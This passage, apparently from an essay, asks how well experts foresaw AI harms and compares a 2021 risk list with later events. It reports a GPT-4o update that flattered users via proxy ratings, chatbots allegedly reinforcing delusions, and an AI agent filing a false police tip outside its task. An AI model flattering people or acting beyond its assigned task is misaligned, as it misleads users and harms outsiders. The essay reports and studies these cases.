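The collection as a whole has a similar problem. The agency chose its cases on the advice of its editors and of experts on health and environmental hazards, and asked people who knew each case well to write the chapters. Needleman, for example, co-wrote the chapter on lead. This is a sensible way to learn how warnings fail, but it can't show how often new technology does harm.

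Suppose companies release 1,000 new products. Twenty do serious harm that nobody expected, 50 bring great benefits that nobody expected, and the rest do roughly what their makers intended. A historian who studies the 20 disasters will find warnings, delays and victims in every case, and readers may conclude that new products usually turn out this way. A historian who studies the 50 great successes would give the opposite impression. Cowen's use of the printing press as a guide to AI has this weakness, since people remember printing because it changed the world.

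Lists of disasters also leave out harms that nobody has traced. If Needleman had not measured lead in children's teeth, leaded petrol might have stayed off such lists for another decade. A product that caused a disaster can also do good. Doctors now use thalidomide to treat a painful complication of leprosy and a cancer of the bone marrow, under strict rules to prevent pregnancy.

The best remedy is to choose the technologies before looking at how they turned out. This is possible in medicine because regulators list every drug they approve. A 2017 study by the physician Nicholas Downing and colleagues tracked all 222 new drugs that the United States approved between 2001 and 2010. By early 2017, 71 (32%) had a new safety problem serious enough to prompt a withdrawal, a prominent warning on the label or a public alert. Only three had been withdrawn for safety reasons. Among the 71, regulators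 typically first acted about four years after approval.

These results support modest pessimism. Nearly a third of the drugs had unexpected harms, even though companies had tested them all on people first. But regulators usually responded by warning doctors, and left the drug on sale because they thought its benefits still outweighed its harms. The study didn't count unexpected benefits, so it can't show whether they were larger than the unexpected harms. For most other technologies, nobody keeps a complete list to sample from. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's sample of large projects also wasn't limited to disasters, but their study didn't measure suffering.

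### How far the past is a guide to a singularity

Output per worker in early industrial Britain grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, which is slow by the standards of a singularity. Crafts thinks the period is a poor guide to what AI might do because it isn't an example of rapid technological progress taking income from workers. The weavers show that even slow progress can ruin a large group of people, but we can't tell from their case how many would suffer if technology advanced ten or a hundred times as fast.

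Faster change might shorten the suffering. If everything had happened ten times as fast, 60 years of slow wage growth would have become six, and a weaver could have lived to enjoy the recovery. But the recovery depended partly on people building railways, training for new jobs and persuading Parliament to extend the vote. Harm to health also takes time to appear, whatever the pace of invention. Lenz could not have linked thalidomide to birth defects until the babies were born.

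A larger difference is that British employers continued to need workers, and both explanations of the recovery depend on this. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, new technology created tasks that only people could do. In Allen's, investment raised wages because an extra loom was of little use without someone to run it, so each worker became more valuable as owners bought more machines. If AI could run the looms and do the new tasks as well, as many people expect in a singularity, neither process would raise wages. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor".

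Acemoglu and Johnson think AI could still help workers if companies designed it to give them better information and new tasks instead of replacing them. That seems possible with the AI of the next few years, but it would be much harder to sustain during a singularity.

Workers in today's democracies have the vote, a protection the weavers lacked. Most British men could not vote until 1884, long after the weavers' trade had collapsed.

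## What AI has already done to people that was not expected

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers had listed ways they thought such systems might hurt people. Comparing that list with what happened is a small test of how well people can foresee harm from AI. It is a fairer test than looking back at older technologies, because a historian already knows which products went wrong and can easily pick out the warnings that came true.

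### A list from 2021

In the summer of 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, finished *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). It described 21 risks from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and marked each "observed" if it had already appeared or "anticipated" if it had not. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which combined many such lists, started from a follow-up paper by Weidinger, because that paper and related ones were among the most cited and their categories overlapped with those of other lists. The 2021 list is therefore a reasonable guide to what specialists expected.

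| Harm since 2022 | Nearest entry in the 2021 list | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots encouraging self-harm (alleged) | A test chatbot had already done this | Foreseen |
| AI-aided cyberattacks | AI helping to write malicious code | Foreseen |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Users trusting humanlike chatbots too much | Foreseen in kind |
| Chatbots reinforcing delusions (alleged) | False answers strengthening unfounded opinions | Foreseen in kind |
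| Companies not hiring (cause disputed) | AI displacing workers | Foreseen in kind |
| An AI sending police a false tip | None | Not foreseen |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, because a broad enough entry covers almost any harm. For example, the list includes psychological harm, but its example is a user's disappointment when a chatbot can't do what he hoped. That is very different from a man no longer seeing his friends because he prefers talking to ChatGPT. The list also has no dates, sizes or probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a harm was larger than its authors expected.

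### The model that flattered people

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. The response lag was about five days, compared with decades for leaded petrol.

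OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new source of ratings. These clicks are a proxy objective for what helps people, but people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI thinks this change and several others, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

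OpenAI's tests had mostly gone well, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of its pre-release tests was designed to detect flattery.

OpenAI did not expect this result, but it had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time and had published rules against it for the model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. In Merton's terms, this looks more like error than ignorance, because people had worried about the right risk but nobody had created a test for it.

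OpenAI was less prepared for people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It says this was less common even a year earlier and had not been a main concern. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed in a similar way.

OpenAI's account does not estimate how many people the update hurt. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update had seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be 5,000 people. A trial with 50,000 users would have had only a 39% chance of including even one such person, so a rare harm can easily go undetected in a small test and still affect thousands.

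### Whether chatbots make people lonely

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week experiment. Seven researchers at MIT and four at OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to typing, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

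Participants were randomly assigned to versions, so differences between these groups are good evidence of cause. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot. People who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although this advantage disappeared among heavy users. The estimated effects on loneliness were only 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. These estimates don't rest on random assignment alone, because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the version itself affected. People averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.35 when typing.

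More worryingly, people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how long to talk. The researchers allowed for how lonely people were at the start, so the explanation can't simply be that lonely people talk more. Something that happened during the study could still have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. For example, a man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT every evening because of the break-up.

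The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot. Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely on average and spent slightly less time with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The study also provides little evidence about the people psychiatrists and parents worry about most, because the average participant was 40 years old and used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and nobody averaged as much as half an hour.

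Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital studied a younger group, aged 15 to 22, in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% or so had all used AI as a companion, roughly four-fifths of those who had done so would still have such a friendship.

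Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of being very lonely than those who didn't, after Gallup adjusted for other factors. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 25% of the others were very lonely, 70% higher odds would mean that 36% of the companion users were.

Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI makes them lonely, or something else causes both. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) adds that Gallup did not choose its participants at random in 14 of the 16 countries, so the percentages may not hold for young people in general. Short videos are another possible cause. NDTV's *More Connected, More Lonely?* reports that scrolling through them was the only online activity Gallup linked to lower wellbeing after adjustment.

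People can also depend on chatbots to think for them. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed American adults and found that 39% of those who used language models said they were growing too dependent on them for answers, and 22% had felt manipulated. Yet most users also reported benefits, such as learning something new or getting better advice than their family or friends might have given. Weidinger and colleagues had argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people learn to rely on it.

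These studies give good reason to think that some people have become dependent on chatbots, but they don't show how many of them would have been happier without chatbots.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may have to decide whether AI caused the harm to individual users. On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Arizona and six other states each sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) summarises their claims that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan violent attacks. Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits.

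OpenAI replied that no system is perfect, but that it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls. It also said it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry instead of one company. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* points out that the allegations don't by themselves make OpenAI liable, and no court has yet upheld them.

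The flattering update makes part of the states' case more believable. A person who is losing touch with reality needs somebody to disagree with him, and OpenAI accepts that its model agreed too readily for a few days. But a transcript can't show what the person would have done without ChatGPT.

Counting suicides among chatbot users does not settle whether chatbots contribute to them either. If ten in every 100,000 people took their own lives each year, there would be 50,000 such deaths among 500 million users even if chatbots had no effect, and lawyers could find many cases in which the person had been talking to ChatGPT. If chatbots raised the rate by just 1%, they would cause 500 deaths a year, but the increase would be very hard to see in national statistics.

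No one can yet say how long it took to respond to these harms, because it is unclear when they began or whether the new safeguards work. ChatGPT for Teens came out about 16 months after the update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states have also asked for limits on AI models that can improve themselves, unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. If the states won, a legal challenge over harm from today's chatbots would help to slow the feedback loop that could lead to an intelligence explosion.

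### People whom companies never hired

Weidinger and colleagues expected AI to take over some work in customer service, translation and programming. They thought the risk of widespread unemployment was fairly low in the short to medium term, and worried more that most of the new jobs would be badly paid. They did not describe companies keeping their staff but not recruiting.

AI may already be reducing white-collar hiring in the United States. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and names AI as a possible cause.

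Other causes could produce the same figures. Many companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and may have been correcting that mistake since. Higher interest rates made expanding more expensive, and some office work may have moved abroad. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause at first. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old, and models could not yet do most office jobs. AI is a more plausible explanation for the later part of the decline. Managers may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, in which case people would have lost out on jobs that AI could not yet do.

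Economists could separate some of these explanations by comparing jobs within the same company. High interest rates would discourage a firm from hiring both programmers and site managers, while AI should mainly affect the programmers, and only once it could write good code. Nobody can measure a response lag until someone establishes the cause. The gap is also only about 1% of American jobs, so it fits Todd's finding that AI has had no large effect on employment.

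If AI is making it harder for graduates to find work, the people harmed can't identify themselves, as was the case with leaded petrol. A graduate who gets no reply to 80 applications can't tell whether to blame AI, interest rates or her CV, whereas a worker replaced by a machine knows why she lost her job.

### Cyberattacks and a false tip

The 2021 list was most accurate about cyberattacks. AI coding tools still needed a lot of human help then, but Weidinger and colleagues expected later ones to make malicious software easier to produce. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-aided attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. Good security practice would have prevented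 nearly all the attacks it had seen.

The official warning came two to three months after attacks began to rise. The remedy already existed, but each organisation has to apply it for it to work. A clinic that puts off updating its computers can lose its patients' records to an attack that experts described five years earlier. The number of attacks is a poor measure of suffering, because a stolen mailing list may hurt nobody while a locked hospital system can delay an operation.

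The list has no entry for an AI that does something harmful to outsiders without anyone asking it to. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents have sometimes acted outside the tasks people gave them. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip had been marked as spam, but that the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

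This tip seems to have hurt nobody. A more convincing one might have led detectives to question an innocent man, or raised the hopes of a murdered woman's parents.

Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that depended on abilities several years away, and referred readers to other work on AI safety. This is partly why the false tip was missing from their list, so its absence does not show that nobody could have foreseen such an event.

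### Good surprises

The same list leaves out benefits, some of which were clearly unexpected. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its library, certified the proof as correct the next day. The typical AI researcher had not expected a result of this kind until the 2050s. But a theorem doesn't directly relieve suffering, and this one may not have a practical use for decades, if ever.

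Time saved in the laboratory could help people sooner. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. The study came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, two of which develop AI. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. AI seems to be producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them, which is the delay that sceptics of very fast medical progress expect.

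The benefits to ordinary users are even harder to count. If a chatbot talks a frightened man through a panic attack, he is unlikely to tell a journalist and has no reason to call a lawyer. Harms are better documented than benefits, so a collection of news reports and lawsuits will make AI look worse than it is. Some harms are poorly documented too, as the hiring figures show, but that doesn't reliably correct the bias.

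### What much faster change would alter

Five of the six harms in the table resemble something on the 2021 list. This suggests that experts can foresee the general kinds of harm a few years ahead, even if they miss the specific form. They may not be able to do so in a singularity. The list was about five years old by late 2026. If AI progressed ten times as fast, a new list would be equally out of date after six months. Abilities left out of the list as too distant would also arrive while it was still in use.

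OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because it controlled the only copies. The attackers in the British warning were using cheap open models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them, or illegally resold access to other models. OpenAI's quick response is therefore weak evidence that people could respond quickly to a harmful model that had already spread.

Quick detection would also matter more. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in the two months Anthropic took to detect the false tip as it now does in 20 months. Agents would be far more capable by then, and many more would probably be at work.

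Research on how AI affects people would fall further behind the technology, because loneliness and dependence take time to develop. Fang and colleagues published their results on GPT-4o in March 2025, and by late 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6. If models improved much faster, several better ones might replace the model being studied before a four-week trial ended, and researchers would learn how it had affected people only after everyone had stopped using it.

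None of this shows how much people would suffer in a singularity. The harms since 2022 occurred while people still did most of the world's work and could switch off almost any AI that misbehaved. They are also only a few well-known cases, so the share that experts foresaw might be quite different in a complete record.

### The records a fair test needs

A better test would begin with a new list of harms and benefits that gives each one a probability, a date and a likely size. Without those details, a forecaster can write "psychological harm" and claim to have predicted almost anything. People who hadn't seen the outcomes could decide in advance what would count as a match for each entry.

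Researchers would also need a record of incidents that doesn't depend on newspapers or courts. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report incidents involving the systems they use internally. The Philadelphia case shows why such reports matter, since the police learned what had happened only when Anthropic told them. The record should state how many people or agents were using each system, because 50 incidents would be much more alarming among 1,000 users than among 500 million.

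To establish that a product causes harm, researchers need to compare similar people with and without it, and rare harms require very large groups. If one person in 1,000 has a serious mental health crisis each year, and a chatbot raises that risk by a fifth, a trial would need about 430,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Universities could not easily run a trial that large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could, by releasing an update to randomly chosen users first and later comparing them with everyone else. This would also limit how many people a bad update could hurt.

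With such records, researchers could check each year what share of new harms nobody had listed beforehand. If that share rose whenever AI progress sped up, that would be direct evidence that faster change brings more unforeseen harm. If it stayed the same, the case for expecting a singularity to hurt people in unforeseen ways would have to rely more on theory.
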